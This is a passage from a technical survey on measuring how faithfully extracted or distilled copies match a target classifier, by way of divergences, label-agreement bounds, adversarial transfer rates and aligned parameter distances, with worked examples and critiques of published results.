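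| Measure | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label as the target | Yes | Yes | No |
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.300 | 0.160 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(f \Vert g)$ | 0 | 0.364 | 0.058 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(g \Vert f)$ | 0 | 0.241 | 0.060 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0 | 0.069 | 0.015 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.898 | 1.262 | 0.956 |
| Mean squared logit error | 0 | 0.805 | 0.091 |

Every divergence ranks copy C above copy B, while label agreement ranks them the other way round.

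Divergence can also distinguish between copies with perfect label agreement. Tramèr and colleagues copied several logistic regressions, which are simple two-class models, and the labels matched on every tested input. The total variation distance was below $10^{-9}$, so the copies reproduced the probabilities almost exactly. The distance was around $10^{-3}$ for a face-recognition model, which they copied with about a tenth as many queries as it had parameters.

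### The two directions of KL

The two KL values are almost equal for copy C but differ by half for copy B. In general, the two directions behave alike near a perfect match, so the choice between them matters only if the models differ considerably. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) uses this rule to explain when the choice of direction affects training.

The direction of the KL divergence can change which of two poor copies scores better. Suppose the target outputs (0.50, 0.49, 0.01), the first copy outputs (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), and the second outputs (0.34, 0.33, 0.33). $\mathrm{KL}(f \Vert g)$ is 1.57 for the first copy and 0.35 for the second, because the first gives almost no probability to one of the target's two likely classes. $\mathrm{KL}(g \Vert f)$ is 0.62 for the first copy and 0.89 for the second, because the second puts a third of its probability on a class that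 the target almost rules out.

Either direction of KL divergence can be the right choice. *The Distillation Game* (2026), which studies how to release a model whose outputs are hard to learn from, puts the reference model second to keep the released model from producing outputs that are unlikely under the reference. But *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026), which trained a small language model to imitate a larger one, attributes overconfident outputs to this direction, called reverse KL. Its modified objective raised the entropy of the outputs by 4.9% to 28.6% on three benchmarks. For scoring a copy, $\mathrm{KL}(f \Vert g)$ is the better default because it heavily penalizes a copy that gives almost no probability to outputs to which the target gives substantial probability.

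### When close probabilities guarantee the same label

A copy can have a small divergence from the target and still give a different label, as copy C does. The labels must match if the gap between the target's highest and second-highest probabilities is more than twice the total variation distance.

To prove this, call the target's top class 1, its lead $\lambda$ and the total variation distance $t$. Both models' probabilities add up to 1, so going from $f$ to $g$, the increases and the decreases each total exactly $t$. No single class can gain or lose more than that. For any other class $j$,

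$$g_1 - g_j \;\ge\; (f_1 - t) - (f_j + t) \;\ge\; \lambda - 2t$$

If $\lambda > 2t$, the right-hand side is positive, and class 1 remains on top in the substitute.

In the example, the lead is 0.3. Copy C moves 0.16 of the probability from the first class to the second, so twice its distance is 0.32, slightly more than the lead, and the label changes. If it had moved only 0.14, the label would have stayed the same. Copy B keeps the label even though twice its distance is 0.6, because its errors increase the lead. A distance less than half the lead is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the label to stay the same.

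The argument extends to averages. Choose any threshold $\lambda_0$. If the labels differ on an input, either the target's lead there is below $\lambda_0$, or the distance is at least $\lambda_0/2$. The second can happen on a share of at most $2\bar{t}/\lambda_0$ of the inputs, where $\bar{t}$ is the average distance, because otherwise the average would be higher. Hence

$$\text{share of differing labels} \;\le\; \Pr[\lambda < \lambda_0] + \frac{2\bar{t}}{\lambda_0}$$

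If the average distance is 0.01 and the target's lead is below 0.2 on 5% of inputs, the labels differ on at most 15%.

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, carries this over to KL. With KL in nats,

$$\mathrm{TV}(f, g) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(f \Vert g)}$$

The bound for copy C is 0.170, close to its actual distance of 0.160. The inequality also holds if both sides are averages over inputs. An average KL of 0.0002 nats therefore limits the average distance to 0.01 and gives the 15% bound above. An average KL of 0.02 nats limits the average distance only to 0.1, and the bound on differing labels is then uninformative because it exceeds 100%.

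Even when the KL divergence is tiny, the labels can differ unless the target's top probability is known to be far enough ahead of the second. For example, the outputs (0.501, 0.499) and (0.499, 0.501) have a KL of 0.000008 nats but different labels. A large KL is also possible when the labels match, as with (0.51, 0.49) and (0.99, 0.01), which have a KL of 1.57 nats. Like average agreement, average KL can hide rare failures, since a KL of 10 nats on one input in 1,000 and 0 on the rest averages only 0.01 nats.

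### Why published divergences are hard to compare

A KL figure depends on several choices besides the two models. Here is what some of them do to copy B's score:

| How the scorer calculates KL for copy B | Result |
|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}(f \Vert g)$ with natural logarithms | 0.364 |
| The same with base-2 logarithms, in bits | 0.525 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(g \Vert f)$ | 0.241 |
| At temperature 4 | 0.027 |
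| At temperature 4, multiplied by $4^2$ | 0.438 |
| With the second and third classes merged | 0.311 |
| With only the two likeliest classes, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.381 |

Some researchers divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and so reduces the differences between models. Training formulas often multiply the loss by the square of the temperature to compensate, so a reported training loss can differ greatly from the KL between the models' ordinary outputs. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, for example, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) train at temperature 2 and multiply the loss by 4. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) explain in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that at very high temperatures the training signal approaches that of the squared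 logit error, in which every class counts equally.

The last two rows of the table simulate a service that returns only its most likely classes. The scorer must either merge the missing classes into one or leave them out and rescale the remaining probabilities. Merging can lower KL but cannot raise it, because it hides differences within the merged group. The problem is worse for language models because they spread probability over tens of thousands of word fragments at every step.

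Rounding the target's probabilities limits how precisely a scorer can measure a copy's distance from the target. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked softmax models, rounding to four or five decimals did not affect how often the copies matched the target's labels. But a scorer could never confirm a distance of $10^{-9}$ from probabilities rounded to five decimals. With ten classes and two decimals, each probability can be off by 0.005, so even a perfect copy may appear to be up to 0.025 away from the target.

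Rounding can also turn small probabilities into zeros and make KL infinite. Smoothing, a common fix, replaces zeros with a tiny number, but the choice of number affects the score. For the copy that output (0.7, 0.3, 0), replacing the zero with $10^{-6}$ gives a KL of about 1.06, and $10^{-12}$ gives 2.44. Anyone who reports KL after smoothing should report the replacement value too.

Agreement and KL can rank copies of different models in opposite orders. *Evaluating Query Efficiency and Accuracy of Transfer Learning-based Model Extraction Attack* (Ahamed, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports both measures for copies of two types of CIFAR-10 classifier. With 5,000 queries, the copy of a small convolutional network had 61.59% agreement and a KL of 0.0322. The copy of a ResNet, a deeper kind of image network, agreed with its target less often, 51.74% of the time, but its KL was 66 times lower,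 at 0.000486. Within each type, both measures improved as the number of queries grew.

The paper does not state the logarithm base, the temperature or the method of averaging, but the bounds above can be used to check the reported KL. If 0.000486 is an ordinary average in nats, the average total variation distance is at most 0.016. Labels can then differ on 48% of images only if the target's lead is below 0.2 on at least about a third of all images. That would be surprising for a target that is right 76% of the time. One possible explanation is that the total was divided by the number of classes as well as the number of images, which would make KL ten times too small. Whatever the cause, it would be unwise to compare these KL values across the two network types, let alone with another paper's.

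"Fidelity" can also refer to a comparison of numerical outputs. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) uses it for $R^2$, the share of the variation in the target's outputs that the copy's outputs account for. A fidelity of 0.94 in this sense does not imply 94% label agreement.

### An attack that aims at the probabilities

In *Marich*, Karmakar and Basu (2023) made matching probabilities the explicit goal of an extraction attack. They call two models distributionally equivalent if, for every input distribution, inputs and predicted labels have the same joint distribution under both models. Since both models receive the same inputs, the KL divergence between the joint distributions is the average of $\mathrm{KL}(f(x) \Vert g(x))$ over the inputs. This average is zero for every input distribution only if the probabilities match on every possible input, as functional equivalence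 requires.

The attack chooses its queries using a supposed upper limit for KL, the cross-entropy minus the *substitute's* entropy. The exact formula for KL subtracts the *target's* entropy. The replacement gives an upper limit only if the substitute's entropy is never higher than the target's, which the proof assumes on the grounds that the substitute learns from the target. Copy C is a counterexample. Its entropy is 0.949, so the supposed limit is 0.956 − 0.949 = 0.007, but its KL is 0.058. The attack may still choose good queries, and the measured results do not depend on the proof.

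Karmakar and Basu gave the attack only the target's labels and compared it with five other ways of choosing queries, including random choice. In the two cases in the main text, its copies had a KL divergence two to four times lower than the others. In the appendix, which covers more cases, it was two to ten times lower. The advantage in label agreement ranged from almost nothing to about 30%, so attacks that barely differed in agreement sometimes differed much more in KL divergence.

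These ratios do not show how close the copies were, because a drop in KL from 6 to 2 gives the same ratio as a drop from 0.3 to 0.1. In one of the two main cases, the target was a ResNet with 91.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the copy was a smaller network with 56.11%, so their labels must differ on at least 35.7% of the test images. The attack aims for distributional equivalence, but this copy did not achieve it.

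### How closely students match their teachers

Research on knowledge distillation shows that matching probabilities is hard even under favourable conditions. In distillation, a developer trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, usually with full access to both. In a 2021 experiment by Stanton and colleagues, both networks were ResNet-20s, so the student could in principle have become an exact copy. On CIFAR-100 test images, it predicted the same label as the teacher 77.2% of the time, and the average $\mathrm{KL}(f \Vert g)$ was 0.836.

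The training process was the main cause. Even on the training images, agreement reached only 83.3% after 5,000 passes through the data. When Stanton and colleagues started the student from a mixture of random weights and at least 37.5% of the teacher's final weights, agreement on those images rose to nearly 100%. A copier can't start this way because it doesn't have the teacher's weights. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement always fell short of 100%, even when teacher and student had the same architecture.

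Closer imitation did not always make the student more accurate. Stanton and colleagues trained one student on the teacher's training images and another on fresh images. The student trained on fresh images agreed with the teacher more often and had lower KL divergence from it, but its test accuracy was lower.

As a control, they also trained a second student in the same way with a different teacher. It often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as that teacher's own student did, so much of the agreement came from the students being good at the task. The same control would work for extraction, with divergences as well as labels.

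Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, built on this idea in a larger study of more than 4,000 models. They measured Jensen–Shannon divergence, the straight-line distance between probability vectors, label disagreement, and disagreement in the ranking of the classes. One control was a network trained without the teacher, from the same initial weights but with the data in a different order. The other was a student whose teacher always gave every class the same probability. They counted knowledge as transferred only if the real student was significantly closer to the teacher than both controls were on most of the measures.

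The improvement was often small, and it varied between datasets. Where it was substantial, agreement rose more on inputs that the teacher got wrong than on those it got right. The researchers treat this as a safety concern, but part of the difference may arise because agreement on the errors had more room to rise. If a control agrees with 95% of the teacher's correct answers and 40% of its errors, the student can gain at most 5 points on the correct answers but 60 on the errors.

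Shared errors can still be good evidence of copying. Agarwal and colleagues trained five small student networks on the outputs of each of six teacher models, which classify sprays of particles from collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. The students repeated even mistakes that only their own teacher made. The difficulty of the inputs can't easily explain such mistakes, since the other teachers classified the same inputs correctly.

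### Uses that depend on matching confidence

Membership inference is an attack that tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It can exploit models' tendency to be more confident about records they have trained on, so a copy can replace the target in this attack only if its confidence follows a similar pattern. Karmakar and Basu tested this with a target that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Membership inference was right 87.99% of the time on the target, 84.47% on their copy and 78.00% on the best copy from a competing method.

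The published rates imply that three quarters of the records were members, so always answering "member" would score 75%. The paper's copy clearly beats that, and the competing copy barely does. In another test, always answering "member" would have scored about 90%. The paper's ResNet copy scored 90.40%, but it recognised 99.27% of the members and only 10.54% of the non-members.

The choice of non-members is another weakness. In the digits test, the non-members were handwritten letters from a different collection, so the attack could succeed by telling letters from digits, without detecting which digits the target had trained on. Using digits that the target had never seen would be a better test.

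A model's confidence also matters when people act on it. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), a survey, treats calibration and closeness to the teacher's probabilities as separate tests, because only calibration measures whether the probabilities are justified. A copy with zero divergence from the target has the same calibration, good or bad. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) warns that a copy that only ranks the classes in the same order may be poorly calibrated even if the target is well calibrated. However, Stanton and colleagues found that when the teacher was a group of networks with averaged probabilities, the student that matched it most closely was always the best calibrated. Checking calibration requires true labels, which a copier may not have.

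Copies with similar agreement can also differ from one another in confidence. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* measures this with Rashomon Capacity, which is in effect a Jensen–Shannon divergence across many models, weighted to make it as large as possible. Among perturbed versions of one copied income classifier, it rose from 0.22 to 0.69 as the perturbations grew. The published formula cannot give values below 1, so these figures are presumably its exponent, which is at most 1 bit with two classes. Like ambiguity, the measure can rise but not fall as the researcher samples more models.

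## What does the transfer rate of adversarial examples show?

Someone with a copy of a model can use it to make adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that change a model's answer, and then send them to the original. The transfer rate is the share that also change the original's answer. It directly measures how useful the copy is for preparing an attack on the original. Many papers also treat it as a sign of how similar the two models are, but it is weaker evidence of that because adversarial examples often transfer between models trained separately.

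### Why one alteration can fool two models

A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, each with its own label, and the borders between them are called decision boundaries. Most test images lie well inside a region, where any two good models tend to agree. An adversarial example lies just beyond the substitute's boundary, so the target's label for it depends on where the target's own boundary lies near it.

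Suppose an alteration moves an image by 0.030, past the substitute's boundary, which is 0.020 away in that direction. The target's label also changes if its boundary is 0.025 away, but not if it is 0.060 away. The models agree on the original image in both cases, so label agreement on the test set would not reveal the difference. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) builds a similarity measure on this reasoning. With an ideal attack, each example would test whether the two boundaries near an image differ by more than the permitted alteration.

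*Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) states the common expectation that a copy with high label agreement should have a similar boundary and therefore a high transfer rate. This is plausible, but agreement on test images mostly measures how the models behave far from the boundary.

Models can also have similar boundaries when neither was copied from the other. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that even different types of model learn boundaries that lie very close together. One explanation, summarised in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020), is that models trained for the same task rely on the same "non-robust features", which are patterns that help predict the label but that a small change to the input can reverse.

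The similarity may not extend far from the original image. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that the boundaries of several image classifiers aligned well near an image, but that their labels differed farther away. A high transfer rate is therefore evidence that models are similar close to the images tested, but only weak evidence that they are similar in the rest of the input space.

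### Which inputs count as successes

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, and a targeted attack aims for a particular one. Suppose the substitute labels an altered photograph of a cat "dog" and the target labels it "frog". This counts as untargeted transfer, because both labels are wrong. It does not count as targeted transfer if the attacker wanted "dog". With only two classes, the two kinds of attack are the same, because there is only one wrong label.

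For original inputs $x_i$ and altered inputs $x'_i$, the untargeted transfer rate is

$$\frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[g(x'_i) \ne g(x_i) \text{ and } f(x'_i) \ne f(x_i)]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[g(x'_i) \ne g(x_i)]}$$

The formula printed by Oliynyk and colleagues mistakenly compares $f(x'_i)$ with itself, so the target's label can never count as changed. It should compare $f(x'_i)$ with $f(x_i)$, the target's label for the original.

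Even after that correction, the formula has the form "if the substitute's label changes, the target's label changes". This is logically true whenever the first part is false, so an input that fails to fool the substitute would count as a success. The formula gives the right answer only if the scorer removes those inputs first.

The choice of inputs can change the rate considerably. Suppose a scorer alters 1,000 images. Of these, 800 fool the substitute, and 600 of those 800 also change the target's label. The target had already mislabelled the originals of 100 of the 800, and its label changed on 90 of those 100.

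| Inputs counted | Calculation | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| All altered images | 600 / 1,000 | 60% |
| Images that fool the substitute | 600 / 800 | 75% |
| Images that fool the substitute and that the target first labelled correctly | 510 / 700 | 73% |
| All altered images, with the corrected "if" formula | (600 + 200) / 1,000 | 80% |

The 60% figure is useful to an attacker who wants to know how many attempts will succeed, but it depends on both how easily the substitute is fooled and how similar the models are. The 75% figure is better for judging the copy because it leaves out attempts that failed to fool the substitute.

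Excluding the target's existing errors matters more when a paper counts every wrong label as a success, instead of every changed label. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) defines success as both models missing the true label, and divides by all inputs, so even unaltered images can count as successes. For the best CIFAR-100 copy by Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, the published accuracies and agreement imply a success rate of between 14% and 24% on unaltered test images, because both models were already wrong on that share of them.

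*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) avoids the problem by counting only images that the target classifies correctly before they are altered. Hwang and colleagues require both models to classify the original image correctly, and they average the results of transferring examples in each direction between the models.

Some papers report the target's accuracy on the altered inputs instead, so a lower number means more transfer. In *DeepSteal*, Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021) built copies from partly leaked weights, and examples made on those copies reduced the target's accuracy to about 1–2%. Examples made on the target itself had a similar effect, which is a useful reference point because those made on a perfect copy should do equally well. But accuracy after the attack is hard to interpret without the accuracy before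 it. A fall to 40% is a loss of 55 percentage points for a target that started at 95%, and only 20 for one that started at 60%.

### How large an alteration to allow

Oliynyk and colleagues compared the settings of 12 extraction papers that reported transfer rates. The papers used different algorithms to alter the images and different limits on the size of the change. FGSM makes the alteration in one step, while BIM and PGD use several smaller steps. The table groups the papers by algorithm, and semicolons separate the limits of different papers.

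| Algorithms | Papers | Largest permitted alteration |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4 | 0.03 to 0.24 (seven values); 0.2; 0.25; 0.25 |
| PGD | 4 | 0.03; 0.03; 0.03 and 0.3; 0.5 |
| FGSM and PGD | 2 | 0.01; 0.03 to 0.15 (four values) |
| FGSM, BIM and PGD | 1 | 0.03 and 0.13 |
| FGSM and one other method | 1 | 0.05 to 0.90 (eight values) |

Pixel values usually run from 0 for black to 1 for white, so a limit of 0.01 lets each pixel change by about 2.5 steps on the ordinary 255-step brightness scale. A limit of 0.5 lets an attacker erase the picture by turning every pixel the same middle grey. The target's label would then probably change however well the copy matched the target.

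Larger alterations raise the transfer rate well before that point. In the earlier example, an alteration of 0.030 transferred if the target's boundary was 0.025 away, but not if it was 0.060 away. If the limit rises to 0.1 and the attack uses all of it, the example crosses the boundary in both cases, so a good copy and a poor one get the same result. Oliynyk and colleagues warn that the size of the alteration may affect scores more than the extraction method does.

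The transfer rate also depends on the algorithm used to make the examples. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, transferred examples between 20 image classifiers, none of which was an extracted copy. The average success rate was 46% with untargeted PGD, 64% with untargeted FGSM and over 90% with several other algorithms. Some of these rates exceed the average of about 87% on the networks the examples were made for, which is odd and may reflect how the researchers counted successes. Even so, the rates vary so widely that a transfer rate means little unless the algorithm is named.

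### How much transfer to expect without copying

A transfer rate needs a baseline for the same reason label agreement does. Hwang and colleagues measured transfer between ImageNet classifiers using PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255, or about 0.03. They report scores on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithms are natural, the average score for ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random initial weights corresponds to a transfer rate of about 69%, and the average for 69 different architectures corresponds to about 15%. Neither group contained extracted copies, so a substitute that shares the target's architecture and training data could reach a high transfer rate without learning anything from the target's answers.

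In *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) compared copies with independent models directly. They wanted to help a model's owner recognise stolen copies, so they made the adversarial examples on the target and tested them on other models, the reverse of the usual direction. The copies had learned from the target's labels, and the independent models from the true labels. An example succeeded only if the tested model gave the same wrong label as the target.

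| Largest permitted alteration | Success on copies | Success on independent models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85% | 42% |
| 0.15 | 98% | 75% |

Random guessing among ten classes would succeed 10% of the time. The researchers suggest that independent models did much better partly because similar classes, such as cats and dogs, are easy to confuse. Shared training data also contributed, since independent models trained on different data had lower success rates.

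The larger alteration raised both rates but reduced the difference between them from 43 to 23 percentage points. The difference would probably be even smaller for ordinary adversarial examples, because Lukas and colleagues searched for examples that transfer to copies but not to independent models. Their examples separated the two groups better than those from standard attacks did, especially when the limit on alteration was small.

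When an example barely crosses the target's boundary, even a small shift in that boundary can stop it from transferring, so a low transfer rate does not necessarily mean that the copy is poor. Lukas and colleagues also tested IPGuard, an earlier method that chooses examples close to the target's boundary. These examples succeeded on 17.61% of trials with copies and 16.29% with independent models.

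Knowing what predicts transfer helps in choosing a fair baseline. Mamede and colleagues trained 60 detectors of manipulated face images, using six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. Pretraining means first training a model on another task, then using the resulting weights as a starting point. They tested every ordered pair of detectors with two attacks, AutoAttack and CW-EOT, at a limit of 8/255. The next table shows how many percentage points higher the transfer rate was when two detectors shared a feature, with pairs matched on the other relevant features.

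| Shared feature | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Broad type of architecture | 3.73 | 7.12 |

The most important feature depended on the attack method. If one substitute shares the target's architecture and another shares its training data, changing the method could therefore reverse their ranking. To isolate the effect of the target's answers, the baseline model should have the same architecture, pretraining and training images as the substitute, but learn from labels that did not come from the target. The attack and its limit should also be the same for both models.

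The study has limits as a guide to extraction. It trained each combination only once, so it cannot show how much the rates vary between training runs. It also attacked only fake images and counted an attack as successful when a detector labelled the image authentic, so the results don't cover attacks that make detectors label authentic images as fake.

Similarity between the networks' internal activations is a less reliable guide to transfer. Klause and Bunzel found no consistent correlation between the two. Their decision tree, which took the similarity scores and the number of layers as inputs, predicted success rates accurately for two groups of attacks. However, the average rates for the attacks in those groups were all 92–94%, with a standard deviation of about 3 points, so always guessing the average would also have been accurate.

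Transfer can also vary widely between examples, which an average rate doesn't show. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that Katzir and Elovici (2021) found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular example would transfer to an unseen model. An attacker who can try several versions is much more likely to succeed. In the experiment by Mamede and colleagues, the average rate from a single source detector was 7.21% with AutoAttack and 19.52% with CW-EOT. When a success with any of the other 59 detectors and either method was enough, the rate was 96.37%. A paper that keeps the best result from several substitutes therefore doesn't measure the quality of one copy.

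### What a 100% transfer rate means

Jagielski and colleagues obtained a 100% transfer rate with nearly exact copies of small neural networks. They calculated the first layer's weights directly, then used training to correct its biases and find the remaining weights. To test transfer, they ran PGD for 20 steps, limiting perturbations to 0.1 for MNIST's handwritten digits and 0.03 for CIFAR-10.

A high rate is what we should expect from such copies. If two models agree on both the original and the altered input, any change in the substitute's label is also a change in the target's. Transfer can therefore fail only where the models disagree on at least one of the two inputs. Among the examples that fool the substitute,

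$$\text{share that fail to transfer} \;\le\; \text{disagreement on originals} + \text{disagreement on altered inputs}$$

A functionally equivalent copy agrees with the original model on every input, so every adversarial example that fools the copy transfers to the original. High agreement on ordinary test images does not guarantee this, because the models may still disagree on the altered images.

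The transfer rate can be high even when the two models disagree. Suppose the substitute labels every altered cat image "dog" and the target labels every one "frog". The untargeted transfer rate is 100%, because any wrong label from the target counts, yet the models never agree on an altered image. If a transfer counted only when both models gave the same wrong label, the rate would be 0%.

Transfer can also be high because the target is fragile. If almost any change of the permitted size alters the target's label, examples from almost any substitute will transfer. Random changes of the same size are a useful control. If they alter the target's label nearly as often as the adversarial examples do, the transfer rate is weak evidence about the copy.

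The MNIST results also show that the transfer rate can reach its maximum for very good copies that still differ in accuracy. It was 100% for targets with 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 parameters, but label agreement on the test set was 100% for only the two smallest targets, 99.95% for the third and 99.31% for the largest. The remaining disagreements probably involved images that fell between the almost identical boundaries of the target and its copy, while the adversarial examples went well past both. Smaller alterations might have revealed the difference.

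A transfer rate of 100% on a finite sample also leaves some uncertainty about the true rate. If the true rate were 99.7%, 1,000 independent examples would still all transfer about one time in twenty.

A copy can have a low transfer rate and still do well by other measures, such as test accuracy. Lukas and colleagues trained some copies on adversarial examples to make them harder to fool, a method called adversarial training. Those copies had a test accuracy of 89.75%, slightly above the target's 89.30%. Yet adversarial examples made on the target succeeded on them only about 15% of the time at a limit of 0.025, far below the 75% the researchers required to identify a model as a copy.

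However, *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that examples made on adversarially trained models transferred better than those made on ordinary ones. The same copy could therefore have a low transfer rate when the examples come from the target and a high one when they come from the copy, so reports of a transfer rate should state which model produced the examples and how the copy was trained.

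## When is the distance between two models' parameters meaningful?

The distance between two models' parameters can be computed without evaluation inputs. But models with very different weights can compute the same function, so the distance means little unless the scorer accounts for this.

### Different weights, same function

Take a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output. Each neuron multiplies the input by its input weight and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network multiplies each result by that neuron's output weight and adds them up. Here are three such networks:

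| Network | Input weights | Output weights | Output for input 3 | Output for input −3 | Distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1 | 2, 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| B | −4, 0.5 | 0.25, 4 | 6 | 3 | 6.3 |
| C | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 9 | 0 | 2 |

Networks A and B give the same output for every input, although the straight-line distance between their weights is $\sqrt{5^2 + 1.5^2 + 1.75^2 + 3^2} \approx 6.3$. Network C is much closer to A but outputs 0 for every negative input.

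The scorer has to align A and B to compare them fairly. B's second neuron corresponds to A's first, so the scorer pairs them, then doubles the input weight of B's neuron and halves its output weight. This turns 0.5 and 4 into 1 and 2, as in A. For the other pair, the scorer multiplies the input weight of B's neuron by ¼ and its output weight by 4, and the distance is then zero. The factors must be positive, because ReLU treats positive and negative numbers differently.

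In 2020, Carlini and colleagues aligned larger networks in the same way, one layer at a time. They paired the neurons with a greedy matching algorithm, chose one positive factor for each pair, and divided the matching weights in the next layer by that factor. If the target and the copy have different architectures, their weights do not correspond one to one, so no such distance exists, however similar their outputs are.

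Alignment can also fail for an excellent copy. Some of their copies differed from the target by at most $2^{-45}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-14}$, on all but one in a billion inputs, yet the procedure could not match the weights. The researchers suspect that reordering and rescaling are not the only changes that preserve the function. A simple example supports them:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x \qquad\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1) - 1 = x$$

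Two networks can both return their input unchanged even when no reordering or rescaling of their neurons turns one into the other. A large distance between their parameters after alignment therefore doesn't prove that two networks compute different functions.

Which parameter differences a scorer should ignore also depends on which outputs have to stay the same. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) lists further changes to the last layer that preserve every label, such as multiplying all its weights and biases by the same positive number. If a two-class model's logits differ by 1, doubling them keeps the label but raises its probability from 73% to 88%. A scorer who ignores this change therefore treats two models with different probabilities as identical.

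### Measuring the remaining error

After alignment, let $e_i = |\hat\theta_i - \theta_i|$ be the error in the $i$-th of $n$ weights. Papers summarise these errors in several ways:

- The largest error is $\max_i e_i$.
- The mean absolute error is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i$.
- The root mean square (RMS) error is $\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^2}$, which gives large errors more weight.
- The relative error is $e_i / |\theta_i|$, so an error of 0.001 is 1% of a weight of 0.1 but 100% of a weight of 0.001.
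- The bits of precision are $-\log_2$ of the absolute or relative error. Ten bits correspond to an error of about 0.001, and each further bit halves it.

Suppose a copier recovers 10,000 weights, of which 9,999 are off by 0.000001 and one is off by 0.5. The summaries are very different:

| Summary | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest error | 0.5 |
| RMS error | 0.005 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.00005 |
| Average bits of precision | 19.9 |

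The bad weight barely lowers the average number of bits, because an error of 0.5 still counts as one bit. That average is never lower than the number of bits you get by converting the mean error, which here is only 14.3.

Absolute errors also depend on the scale of the target's weights. A 1% error is 0.01 for A's input weight of −1 but 0.04 for B's matching weight of −4, although the effect on the output is the same. Relative errors avoid this problem but become very large for weights close to zero.

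### When a small average error is not enough

Jagielski and colleagues tested direct weight recovery on networks with one hidden layer of 16 to 512 neurons, trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10. The attack needed the target's logits as 64-bit numbers. On MNIST, it recovered the first layer's weights to an average precision of 23 bits.

For comparison, they also give an average error of 0.0000009 for a network similar in size to one that Batina and colleagues attacked in 2019. The 2019 attack used a side channel, meaning that it inferred the weights from physical signals such as a chip's power use, and its average error was 0.0025, more than 2,000 times as large. However, an error of 0.0000009 corresponds to only about 20 bits. The difference from 23 may come from averaging bits instead of errors, using relative errors, or testing different networks.

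The weight errors do not show how much better the newer copy worked. Batina and colleagues reported that their copy's accuracy was similar to the target's, but they did not report its agreement with the target, and a reader cannot calculate agreement from the average error. For example, a neuron might receive an all-white MNIST image, whose 784 pixels all have the value 1. If every weight is off by 0.0025, the neuron's total input shifts by 1.96 when all the errors have the same sign, but typically by only about 0.07 when their signs are random. Whether either shift changes the label depends on the rest of the network.

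The newer attack also made rare but large errors. About one in 10,000 of its estimates of how the output changed with the input was wrong, and each such error left one weight noticeably wrong. A first layer with 784 inputs and 128 neurons has about 100,000 weights, so we should expect around ten of them to be wrong.

A single bad weight would do limited damage if it did not also corrupt the neuron's bias. The attack finds an input $x^*$ at which the neuron is exactly on the point of switching on. There, the weighted sum of the inputs plus the bias is zero, so the attack calculates the bias as

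$$\hat b = -\sum_j \hat w_j x^*_j$$

If one weight is too large by 0.5 and the corresponding pixel in $x^*$ is 0.8, the bias is too low by 0.4. In an image where that pixel is black, the incorrect weight has no effect because it is multiplied by zero, but the bias is still wrong, so the error enters the neuron's calculation for every image.

The worst copy had 128 hidden neurons and agreed with its target on only 80% of inputs. The reported average agreement for MNIST networks of about that size was 99.98% over five extractions. This copy must have been left out of that average, because a single copy at 80% would have lowered a five-copy average to 96% or less.

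Jagielski and colleagues repaired the copy by training everything except the recovered first-layer weights, which raised agreement from 80% to 99.75%. The errors in the first-layer weights stayed exactly the same, so that layer's parameter distance could not have distinguished the poor copy from the good one.

### Weight errors and output errors

The 2020 attack by Carlini and colleagues was much more precise than the earlier attack, which they also scored on new networks with a single output. They reported the largest weight error alongside two measures of approximate functional equivalence, one that allows exceptions on one input in a billion and one that allows none. The table converts some of their results from powers of two. It lists each architecture as the number of inputs, the number of neurons in each hidden layer and the number of outputs.

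| Architecture | Attack | Largest weight error | Output error, except on one input in a billion | Upper bound on output error for all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | Jagielski and colleagues | 0.31 | 9.2 | 23 |
| 784-32-1 | Carlini and colleagues | $8 \times 10^{-10}$ | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | $6 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 784-128-1 | Jagielski and colleagues | 0.29 | 28 | 34 |
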